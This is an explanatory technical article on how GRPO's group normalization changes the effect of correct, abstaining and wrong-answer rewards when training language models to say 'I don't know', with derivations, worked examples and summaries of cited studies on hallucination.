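# Rewards for correct, abstaining and wrong answers under GRPO's group normalization

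## Why give abstaining its own score, and how does GRPO use a score?

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages in training a large language model. The model answers many questions, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Often the reward has two levels, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Some developers use three levels, with the highest reward for a correct answer, a lower one for "I don't know" and the lowest for a wrong answer. They hope the model will learn to abstain, or decline to answer, when it would probably be wrong.

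Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train a model on rewards for correct, abstaining and wrong answers. It samples several answers to each question, rescales each answer's reward against the others in the group, and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The rescaling changes what the model learns about when to abstain.

### Why two-level grading rewards guessing

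Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations partly to how models are graded. They compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. An unsure student should guess, because only a guess can earn the point.

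The same arithmetic applies to a model. Let q be the probability that an answer it gives is correct. Answering then scores q on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering scores higher whenever q is above zero, even if q is only the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

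Most benchmarks grade this way. Of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Such grading can rank a model higher even when it makes far more errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In that comparison, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of it wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

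A benchmark affects a model only indirectly, through the developers who use its scores to choose between versions. Using the same grade as the training reward affects the model directly, and Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earned 0. Before and after training, they gave the models questions that have no answer, such as word problems missing a necessary fact, and counted how often each model refused.

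Refusals fell in all four models and on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems in a set called UMWP before training and 8% afterwards. The training included no unanswerable questions, so the models were never penalized for refusing one. They had learned to keep answering on solvable problems, and they then did the same on unanswerable ones. Shi and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, so GRPO's rescaling cannot explain the drop in refusals.

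Search agents, which look things up before they answer, show a similar decline. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent with a reward for exactly matching the reference answer. They tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted from the document collection. Within 100 training steps, abstention on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

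Shi and colleagues also tried a fix, replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and giving a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable UMWP problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 harder competition problems. The smallest model refused only 4% of the unanswerable UMWP problems, and it learned to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training problems.

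This fix requires someone to label in advance which questions have no answer. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and accepted about 87% of it. The fix also doesn't cover questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. On those questions, "I don't know" still earns no more reward than a guess.

### The ternary reward and its threshold

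Giving abstention a score of its own closes that gap, and the grader needs no list of unanswerable questions. The ternary reward is

- +1 for a correct answer,
- 0 for abstaining,
- −λ for a wrong answer.

λ (lambda) is the penalty for a wrong answer, in units of the reward for a correct one. Developers most often set λ = 1, as *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does in the best-known use of this reward. Setting λ = 0 restores two-level grading, in which wrong answers and abstentions get the same score.

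Almost everyone would rank the three outcomes in this order. The order alone does not settle when a model should abstain, though; the sizes of the rewards do. If the model answers, it earns +1 with probability q and −λ with probability 1 − q, which on average comes to

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice when (1 + λ)q is greater than λ, or

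q > t\* = λ / (1 + λ).

This t\* is the abstention threshold. Answering earns a higher average reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above t\*. The table gives t\* for several penalties, along with the average reward for answering at three levels of accuracy.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t\* | Answering at q = 0.3 | Answering at q = 0.6 | Answering at q = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
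| 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.85 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −2.5 | −1.0 | +0.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 |

A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when λ is 1 and abstain when λ is 4. With an 85% chance, it should still abstain when λ is 9.

A language model samples its output, so it may answer a question in some attempts and abstain in others. Let p be its answer rate, the probability that it answers the question. Its average reward on that question is then p × [(1 + λ)q − λ]. For a given q, this is linear in p, so the average reward is highest at p = 1 (always answering) if q is above t\* and at p = 0 (never answering) if q is below it.

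The rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the optimum rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states that such a system should abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from rejecting. The same rule applies to the ternary reward, where a wrong answer scores 1 + λ less than a correct one and an abstention scores 1 less. Abstaining is therefore better when (1 + λ)(1 − q) is greater than 1, that is, when q is below λ/(1 + λ).

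A designer can also choose the threshold first and calculate the penalty from it, using λ = t\*/(1 − t\*). A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print 2 for this case in 2025, though their own formula gives 3.) They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each test question, so that the model can adjust to the stakes. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues mostly use an equivalent scale that gives 1 for a correct answer, t\* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The two scales lead to the same decisions because adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the threshold.

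*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), a study of systems that turn questions about medical records into database queries, adds two qualifications. First, Chow's rule is optimal only if the estimate of q is calibrated. An overconfident system will answer too often even with the right threshold. Second, the study's scoring gives +1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question. If a question is unanswerable with probability ε, the exact threshold rises to (λ + ε)/(1 + λ). The plain ternary reward gives 0 for every abstention, so its threshold stays at λ/(1 + λ).

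### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics. DeepSeek later used it to train the much larger model described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). One training step on one question goes as follows.

1. The model samples G answers to the question. These form the group, and G is the group size. Shao and colleagues used 64.
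2. The grader gives every answer a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread.
5. It updates the model, making answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

Steps 3 and 4 are group normalization (some later variants leave out the division). The number that comes out is the advantage of answer i:

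A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or word fragment) in an answer gets the same advantage. The algorithm does not determine which step of the reasoning deserved the credit.

In a group of eight answers under two-level grading, with two correct and six wrong, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, as they do in any group. If one of the six wrong answers had been "I don't know", it would also have got −0.58, because it earns the same 0 as an error. On an easier question, with six correct answers and two wrong, each correct answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The reward for a correct answer is 1 in both groups, but its advantage is three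 times as large in the group where correct answers are rare.

Step 3 subtracts the group's average reward because a reward of 1 means little until one knows what the model usually earns on that question, and learning is steadier when the algorithm reinforces only the difference. PPO gets its point of comparison from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward from a partly written answer. This network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, since the grader usually scores only the finished answer while the value model has to make a prediction at every token. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need a value model, but it does need more sampling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people often run GRPO with far more samples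 per question than PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others in its group.

GRPO also limits how far the model moves in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set range around its value when the model sampled the answer, which limits how much one lucky group can change the model at once. The KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, usually its starting version. Shao and colleagues put this penalty in the training objective rather than the reward, so group normalization does not rescale it.

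### Rewards on paper, advantages in training

The threshold t\* determines what an agent should do to maximize its expected reward. Rescaling every reward with the same two constants would not change t\*. But GRPO's constants vary from group to group because they depend on which answers the model sampled, including how many were abstentions.

There is some evidence that the difference matters in practice. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes TruthRL training runs that scored a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −1, and abstaining −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 or 0, depending on the run. Under these settings, an agent that maximizes expected reward would answer only when its chance of being right exceeded 0, 0.05, 0.125, 0.25 or 0.5, respectively. At −1 the trained models answered nearly everything. At −0.9 the share of questions answered dropped abruptly,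 although abstaining has the higher expected reward there only when the chance of being right is below 5%. Raising the reward further did not make the models steadily more cautious, and the runs ended up close together.

The experiment was preliminary and does not prove that the algorithm is at fault. If the models had almost no chance on some questions and a good chance on all the rest, even a model that maximized reward perfectly would change its behavior sharply once and then stay the same. But the same pattern might also appear if the designed threshold had little effect on training.

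Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, distinguish a rational agent, for which the ternary reward is provably the right one, from a learner that changes in small steps in the direction of its updates. A model trained with GRPO is such a learner, and its updates follow the advantages. The question is whether it still reaches the threshold that the designer chose when setting λ.

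## What does normalization do to the three rewards within one group?

The advantage of an "I don't know" depends on what else the model sampled. Take a group of G answers with n_c correct ones, n_a abstentions and n_w wrong ones. With rewards of 1, 0 and −λ for these, the group's mean reward is

m = (n_c − λn_w) / G.

The standard deviation is the square root of the mean squared reward minus the square of the mean:

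s = √((n_c + λ²n_w)/G − m²).

Subtracting m and dividing by s gives one advantage for each kind of answer:

- correct: A_c = (1 − m)/s
- abstaining: A_a = −m/s
- wrong: A_w = −(λ + m)/s

If every answer in the group has the same reward, the standard deviation s is zero and the group gives no training signal. In any other group, correct answers have a positive advantage because their reward is the highest possible, and wrong answers have a negative advantage because theirs is the lowest. The advantage of an abstention can be positive or negative, depending on the other answers in the group.

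### Shifting and stretching the rewards

Adding a constant to all three rewards shifts the mean by the same constant, so each reward's distance from the mean and the standard deviation stay the same. Multiplying all three rewards by a positive number multiplies both the distances and the standard deviation by that number, which then cancels in the division. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 therefore give exactly the same advantages, in every group, as rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Similarly, if abstaining earns 0, doubling both the penalty and the reward for a correct answer leaves the advantages unchanged.

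This lets us reduce the three rewards to one number. Adding λ to each and dividing by 1 + λ gives a reward of 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct one, and λ/(1 + λ) for an abstention, which is the threshold t\*. The penalty affects GRPO only by setting where the abstention reward lies between the other two. At λ = 1 it is halfway, and at λ = 4 it is four fifths of the way from the wrong-answer reward to the correct-answer reward.

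Reward schemes with different values can therefore have the same effect in training. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the user states a risk level t and an abstention earns 2t − 1, between −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a correct one. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If the rewards are rescaled so that a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, abstaining earns t in both schemes, so they produce identical advantages under group normalization.

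Subtracting the mean cancels the constant, and dividing by s cancels the multiplier. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, warns that switching off the division makes the size of the updates depend directly on the raw scale of the rewards.

### When a group favors abstaining

The advantage of an abstention is −m/s, which is positive when the group's mean reward is below zero, that is, when n_c is less than λn_w. Adding λn_c to both sides and rearranging turns this into

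n_c / (n_c + n_w) < λ / (1 + λ) = t\*.

The left side is the group's hit rate, the share of its answers that are correct, excluding abstentions. GRPO therefore reinforces abstaining when the hit rate is below t\* and suppresses it when the hit rate is above t\*. This is the designer's rule from the ternary reward, with the group's hit rate in place of q, the model's true accuracy when answering. The number of abstentions cancels out, so it affects the size of the advantage but not its sign. Dividing by s can't change the sign either, so the rule also holds for the mean-centred advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean.

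The hit rate is only an estimate of q, and often a rough one. A model with q = 0.6 ought to answer when λ is 1. If it gives five answers in a group of eight, though, there is about a 32% chance that two or fewer of them are correct, and in that case the update favors abstaining. (The threshold that results over many groups depends on the sizes of the advantages as well as their signs, so it need not be t\*.)

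A small group also has only a few possible hit rates. In a group of eight with at least one abstention, the lowest hit rate above zero is 1/7, from one correct and six wrong answers. Changing the penalty between 0 and 1/6 therefore never changes the sign that abstentions get in a given group of eight.

Wei and colleagues use a simpler rule to sort the groups in their TruthRL experiments. They call a group "pro-abstention" if it holds only wrong answers and abstentions, and "anti-abstention" if it holds abstentions and at least one correct answer. When they trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with the ternary reward at λ = 1, the share of abstentions rose over training in pro-abstention groups and fell in anti-abstention groups. The labels describe these trends reasonably well, but some "anti-abstention" groups still push the model toward abstaining. At λ = 1, a group with one correct answer, three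 wrong ones and some abstentions does this, with a hit rate of 0.25.

### A group with all three outcomes

Suppose the model samples eight answers to a question and gets two right, abstains on three and gets three wrong. At λ = 1 the mean reward is (2 − 3)/8 = −0.125. The mean squared reward is 5/8, so the standard deviation is √(0.625 − 0.0156), or about 0.78. A correct answer gets an advantage of 1.125/0.78 = +1.44, an abstention gets 0.125/0.78 = +0.16 and a wrong answer gets −0.875/0.78 = −1.12. At λ = 4 the mean is −1.25 and the standard deviation is about 2.17, so the three advantages become +1.04, +0.58 and −1.27.

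| Penalty λ | Threshold t\* | Each correct answer (2) | Each abstention (3) | Each wrong answer (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | +1.61 | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +1.04 | +0.58 | −1.27 |
| 9 | 0.9 | +0.90 | +0.68 | −1.29 |

The hit rate is 2/5, or 0.4, so the abstentions' advantage changes from negative to positive when t\* rises above 0.4, at λ = 2/3.

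Raising λ from 1 to 4 makes the penalty four times as large, but it makes the advantage of a wrong answer only about 13% more negative. This is because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation of the rewards, which normalization divides by. However large the penalty, the advantage of a wrong answer in this group cannot fall below −√(5/3), or about −1.29.

Most of the change is instead in the abstentions' advantage, which more than triples. Normalization preserves the relative position of abstentions between wrong and correct answers. At λ = 4, their advantage of +0.58 is four fifths of the way from −1.27 for wrong answers to +1.04 for correct ones. In a group like this one, the penalty therefore still affects the spacing of the three advantages after normalization.

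At λ = 1, the advantages of the three abstentions add up to +0.48. Those of the five answers add up to −0.48, with +2.88 from the two correct ones and −3.36 from the three wrong ones. Each correct answer gets the strongest reinforcement in the group, but on balance the group pushes the model toward abstaining. At λ = 4, the totals are +1.73 for abstentions and −1.73 for answers. Che and colleagues use the total for answers to work out whether a model's answer rate will rise or fall.

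The advantage of each correct answer also falls, from +1.44 to +1.04 as λ goes from 1 to 4, even though its reward stays at 1. The same thing happens in every group with all three outcomes, because a larger penalty puts abstentions closer to correct answers after normalization, so correct answers stand out less from the rest of the group.

Pan and colleagues call this the coupling problem. They encountered it when they tried to increase the reward for abstaining on hard questions by replacing the abstention reward of 0 with 1 minus twice the group's hit rate. In the group of eight above, an abstention would then receive a reward of 0.2. Its advantage would rise from +0.16 to +0.31, as intended, but the advantage of a correct answer would fall from +1.44 to +1.32. This drop weakens the signal from correct answers, which are rare on hard questions.

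Pan and colleagues compared this version with the ordinary ternary reward on AbstentionBench, a set of tests for whether models decline questions they should not answer. After 20 training steps, accuracy was 66.3% with the changed reward and 67.1% without it. The scores for abstaining at the right times were almost the same, at 72.6 and 72.5. The drop in accuracy is in the direction expected from the algebra, but with only one run of each version, it could easily be noise.

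### When only two outcomes appear

Many groups lack one of the three outcomes, and in those groups normalization removes the penalty altogether. Suppose k of the G answers earn the higher of two rewards and the other G − k earn the lower one, and call the gap between the two rewards d. The mean lies kd/G above the lower reward. The better answers are therefore (G − k)d/G above the mean and the others are kd/G below it. The standard deviation works out as

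s = d√(k(G − k)) / G.

Dividing by s cancels d, which leaves

- √((G − k)/k) for each answer with the higher reward,
- −√(k/(G − k)) for each answer with the lower reward.

When a group contains only two of the three rewards, the normalized advantages depend only on how many answers received each one. For abstention training, He and colleagues derive this result and point out that a larger penalty does not make a wrong answer's advantage more negative in such a group. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for ordinary training with rewards of 1 and 0.

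For a group of eight, these are all the possible values:

| Answers with the higher reward | Answers with the lower reward | Advantage of each higher one | Advantage of each lower one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 6 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 5 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 3 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 6 | 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer outcome always has the larger advantage in absolute terms. Zhou and colleagues saw this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. As the model improved, the advantages of its correct answers shrank toward zero. Its errors became rare and got large negative advantages.

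The table applies to all three pairs of outcomes, although their reward gaps differ. The gap is 1 between correct answers and abstentions, 1 + λ between correct and wrong answers, and λ between abstentions and wrong answers. The next table shows what happens to these gaps when one answer is better than the other seven. It includes the mean-centred advantage to show how much dividing by the standard deviation changes the result.

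| The one better answer | The other seven | Gap in reward | Mean-centred, λ = 1 | Mean-centred, λ = 4 | Normalized, any λ above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Abstaining | 1 | +0.88 | +0.88 | +2.65 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1 + λ | +1.75 | +4.38 | +2.65 |
| Abstaining | Wrong | λ | +0.88 | +3.50 | +2.65 |

After normalization, a single abstention among seven wrong answers gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the penalty λ is 0.01, 1 or 100. The only correct answer in a group of eight gets the same advantage, although its reward before normalization is higher than an abstention's. At λ = 0, the abstention and the wrong answers earn the same reward, so the abstention's advantage is zero, but any penalty above zero raises it straight to +2.65.

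At the other end of the table, one abstention among seven correct answers gets −2.65, and so does one wrong answer among seven correct ones. The ternary reward distinguishes abstaining from being wrong, but under GRPO the distinction affects the normalized rewards only when both occur in the same group.

Che and colleagues consider a model that has almost stopped answering, so that each group contains at most one answer and the rest are abstentions. In a group of size G, that answer gets a normalized reward of +√(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. These values are about ±2.65 for a group of eight and ±7.94 for a group of 64. A designer who sets λ = 9 wants an error to count nine times as much as a success, but in these groups the two count equally, as they would at λ = 1.

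A single answer of the missing kind is enough for the size of the penalty, λ, to affect the advantages again. If one of the seven wrong answers had been correct, the group would hold one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers. The abstention's advantage would then be +0.90 at λ = 1 and +1.46 at λ = 4.

### TruthRL's two-answer example

Wei and colleagues explain the purpose of the ternary reward with a group of two answers to the same question, one an abstention and the other a hallucination. Their binary reward pays +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so both answers earn −1. Both rewards equal the group's average, so both advantages are zero and the model doesn't learn to prefer either answer. Under the ternary reward, the abstention earns 0 and the hallucination −1, so the abstention has the higher advantage.

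In a group of one abstention and one hallucination, the ternary rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the abstention's advantage is +1 and the hallucination's is −1. At λ = 4 the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 2, but the advantages are the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the general point that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A group of two can never include all three outcomes, so the ternary reward amounts to a ranking, with correct above abstaining above wrong.

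If the two answers are a correct one and an abstention, both rewards give the correct answer an advantage of +1 and the abstention −1. The ternary reward changes the update only in the group with the hallucination. Under the binary reward, an abstention can never have a positive advantage because no answer earns less, and its advantage is negative whenever the group also contains a correct answer. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the binary reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero, while the ternary reward kept it at a meaningful level.

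The example therefore supports a separate reward for abstention, but it gives no reason to prefer one penalty over another, because every penalty above zero would have produced the same two advantages.

### What the software computes

Implementations differ slightly from these formulas. The open-source training library verl, which Pan and colleagues used, adds 0.000001 to the standard deviation before dividing by it. When every reward in a group is the same, the normalized rewards are therefore zero, and there is no division-by-zero error.

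In other groups, the constant multiplies each advantage by s/(s + 0.000001). With one abstention among seven wrong answers, s is about 0.33λ, so the constant reduces each advantage by about three parts in a million at λ = 1 and by only 0.3% even at λ = 0.001. It would matter only if the rewards in a group differed by millionths, because the advantages would then shrink and depend on the scale of the rewards. Che and colleagues leave the constant out of their analysis, which makes no practical difference for ordinary penalties.

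The way verl calculates the standard deviation has a larger effect on the numbers. It uses a function from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, that by default divides the sum of squared distances by G − 1 instead of G. This makes every advantage smaller by a factor of √((G − 1)/G). In a group of eight, the factor is about 0.94, so +2.65 becomes +2.47. In TruthRL's group of two, the advantages become +0.71 and −0.71. The signs and the ratios between advantages stay the same, and normalization still erases the penalty.

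### How many groups keep the penalty

How much this matters depends on how often a group contains all three outcomes. If the model answers a question 90% of the time and is right in 10% of those answers, a group of eight has about a 28% chance of containing all three outcomes, a 53% chance of containing exactly two and a 19% chance of containing only one. With 64 samples, more than 99% of groups would contain all three. Larger groups help less as the model becomes more consistent, because one outcome may be too rare to appear even among 64 samples.

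He and colleagues counted how many different rewards each group contained during training. Groups with three were rare from the start and became rarer. Groups with only one eventually made up the majority, and most of the rest had two. He and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier method failed. That method stated a different threshold in each prompt and set the penalty to match, but the trained models abstained about equally often at every threshold. If the size of the penalty affects training through only a small share of the groups, the model gets little training signal to treat the thresholds differently.

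The erasure may also explain the TruthRL runs in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, where the answer rate dropped abruptly when the reward for abstaining was −0.9 instead of −1, and higher rewards changed little. At −1, abstentions and errors tie, so no group gives abstentions a positive advantage. At −0.9 the gap is only 0.1, but one abstention among seven wrong answers gets the full advantage of +2.65, the same as it would at 0. One would expect this abrupt change and plateau if most of the groups with any signal had only two outcomes. The other possible explanation, a split between hopeless and easy questions, is compatible with this one. The model's answers to such questions are nearly all wrong or nearly all right, so few groups would contain all three outcomes.

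## Which confidence threshold does training actually aim at?

For the same question, one sampled group can push the model toward answering and another toward abstaining. Over many groups, the model follows the average push. The threshold that training aims at is the accuracy q at which this average changes sign.

### The average push on one question

The push is easiest to measure on the log-odds of answering, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer rate. One group changes the log-odds by the sum of its answers' advantages, divided by G and multiplied by the learning rate. Abstentions need no separate term because a group's advantages sum to zero. In the earlier group with two correct answers, three abstentions and three wrong answers, the answers' advantages summed to −0.48 at λ = 1, so the group's push is −0.48/8 = −0.06 before multiplying by the learning rate. The average push is the mean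 of this value over the groups the model might sample.

Che and colleagues calculate the average push for several ways of computing the advantage. Write g for the designed gain, which is the average reward for answering, (1 + λ)q − λ. With mean-centred advantages, the average push is exactly

p(1 − p) × g × (G − 1)/G.

Every factor here except g is positive, so the push favors answering when g is positive and abstaining when g is negative. The threshold is t\*, as designed, for every group size and answer rate. The factor p(1 − p) makes the push weak when the model nearly always answers or nearly always abstains, because few groups then contain both choices to compare.

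Subtracting the group's mean does not move the threshold. Bay and Yearick (2026) give the general reason in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. In a group of G answers, an answer's reward minus the group's mean equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between its reward and the average reward of the other answers. That average does not depend on the answer being scored, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the direction of the average gradient. Only the division by the standard deviation can move the threshold.

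### Two regimes under normalization

GRPO computes the standard deviation from the same rewards it normalizes. At λ = 4, a group with a few wrong answers has widely spread rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks its effect on the update. A group of only correct answers and abstentions has rewards just 1 apart, so the division enlarges its effect. Normalization therefore weights groups differently in the average, depending on the rewards their answers received.

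Che and colleagues find two regimes when the answer rate p is low. The border between them is near p = 1/G, where a group of G responses contains one answer on average.

Well above 1/G, a group contains many answers, so its mean and standard deviation are close to their expected values. Let M₂ = q + λ²(1 − q) be the average squared reward of an answer. Only a share p of the group are answers, so the standard deviation is about √(pM₂). Dividing the mean-centred push, about pg, by this gives

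g × √(p/M₂).

The push still has the same sign as g, so the threshold is still t\*. But a harsher penalty increases the size of the push much less than it increases the size of the designed gain. Che and colleagues computed the push for q = 0.3, a group size of 256 and an answer rate of 5%. Divided by √p, it was −0.38 at λ = 1, −0.71 at λ = 4.5 and −0.79 at λ = 50. The designed gain goes from −0.4 at λ = 1 to −34.7 at λ = 50.

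Well below 1/G, a group almost never contains more than one answer. It contains exactly one with probability of about Gp, and a lone answer gets an advantage of ±√(G − 1), depending on whether it is correct. Averaging over the two cases and dividing by G gives a push of

p × (2q − 1) × √(G − 1).

The penalty has dropped out, and 2q − 1 is the designed gain at λ = 1, so Che and colleagues say that every penalty now acts as an effective penalty of 1. The push changes sign at q = 1/2, whatever threshold the designer chose.

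| Advantage | Answer rate p | Average push (p small) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | Any | about pg | t\* |
| Normalized | Well above 1/G | about g√(p/M₂) | t\* |
| Normalized | Well below 1/G | about p(2q − 1)√(G − 1) | 1/2 |

The push is proportional to √p in the upper regime and to p in the lower one, so a log-log plot of its size against p bends near p = 1/G. Che and colleagues call this bend the knee. It lies at an answer rate of 12.5% for a group of eight, 1.6% for 64 and 0.4% for 256.

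The change from one regime to the other is gradual. Bay and Yearick work out the exact average for rewards with two values, which covers a question that the model always gets right when it answers. At an answer rate of 5%, a group of eight produces only 54% of the push that the large-group formula predicts, and reaching 95% takes a group of 69. With eight samples, no answer rate is both small and far above 1/8, so the middle row of the table applies only to large groups.

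### One answer in a group of eight

Suppose λ = 4.5, so t\* is about 0.82, and the model is right 70% of the time when it answers a particular question. The designed gain is 5.5 × 0.7 − 4.5 = −0.65, so the model should abstain.

In a group with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's normalized advantage is +2.65 with probability 0.7 and −2.65 with probability 0.3, which averages +1.06. Training therefore pushes the model toward answering, even though answering has a lower expected reward than abstaining. With mean-centred advantages, the same answer would average 7/8 × −0.65, or −0.57, and training would push the model toward abstaining.

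At λ = 4.5, this reversal affects every question with q between 0.5 and 0.82. Che and colleagues point out that normalization produces hallucinations in this range, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

A mild penalty can instead discourage answers the designer wanted. At λ = 0.25 the threshold is 0.2, and answering a question with q = 0.4 has a designed gain of +0.25. But if it is the only answer in a group of abstentions, its advantage averages (0.8 − 1) × 2.65 = −0.53, because normalization effectively raises the penalty to 1, four times the intended value. A developer who chose a small penalty to keep the model answering would find it abstaining on such questions once its answer rate on them was low.

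Training aims at the intended threshold only when λ = 1, and then it does so at every answer rate. The rewards are +1, 0 and −1, so swapping the correct and wrong answers in a group exactly reverses the group's push. At q = 1/2, each group is as likely as its swapped version, so the average push is zero. For a given number of answers, more correct ones always mean a stronger push toward answering, so the average push favors answering when q is above 1/2 and abstaining when q is below it. The threshold is therefore the intended 1/2 for any group size.

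### One abstention in a group of eight

Most models start out answering nearly every question. At that stage, the informative groups contain one abstention and seven answers. These groups usually include correct, abstaining and wrong outcomes, so the penalty affects the advantages, but the confidence threshold still moves.

Take λ = 4, where t\* is 0.8, and a question with q = 0.75. The designed gain is −0.25, so again the model should abstain. The table shows the abstention's advantage for each possible number of correct answers. (These figures follow from the advantage formula by direct calculation, and none of the papers reports them.)

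| Correct answers out of 7 | Probability at q = 0.75 | Abstention's normalized advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.3% | +0.99 to +2.65 |
| 3 | 5.8% | +0.68 |
| 4 | 17.3% | +0.43 |
| 5 | 31.1% | +0.18 |
| 6 | 31.1% | −0.15 |
| 7 | 13.3% | −2.65 |

The average is −0.22, so training discourages abstaining. With mean-centred advantages the average would be +0.22.

More than half of the difference comes from the last row, where all seven answers are correct. The abstention's mean-centred advantage there is only −0.88, but dividing by the standard deviation turns it into −2.65. The rest comes from the groups with two or more errors, where abstaining would have saved a lot of reward. The penalties raise the standard deviation in these groups, so the abstention gets only a modest advantage.

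Repeating the calculation for other values of q shows that the sign changes near q = 0.70 instead of 0.80. With a group of eight, λ = 4 therefore makes the model less cautious than the designer intended, even while it still answers most questions. Che and colleagues' formula for the upper regime does not show this because it assumes a large group in which answers are still a minority.

### Where the answer rate comes to rest

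In a large group with λ above 1, the two regimes push in opposite directions on questions with q between 1/2 and t\*. Training pushes the model toward abstaining when it answers often, and toward answering once its answer rate falls below about 1/G. The answer rate should therefore settle in between. Che and colleagues predict that this settling point is proportional to 1/G and increases with q.

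After training, a simple learner with a separate adjustable answer rate for each question stops answering those with q below 1/2 and always answers those with q above t\*. It still answers the questions in between at a low rate that depends on the group size. The designer wanted it to answer none of these, and a larger group brings it closer to that.

"Proportional to 1/G" doesn't specify the constant, and in small groups the resting point can be far from 1/G. The next table gives the average push for the earlier example, with G = 8, λ = 4.5 and q = 0.7. These values again come from a direct calculation that sums over every possible group, not from the paper.

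| Answer rate p | Mean-centred push | Normalized push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.006 | +0.010 |
| 0.1 | −0.051 | +0.065 |
| 0.3 | −0.119 | +0.064 |
| 0.5 | −0.142 | +0.025 |
| 0.7 | −0.119 | +0.001 |
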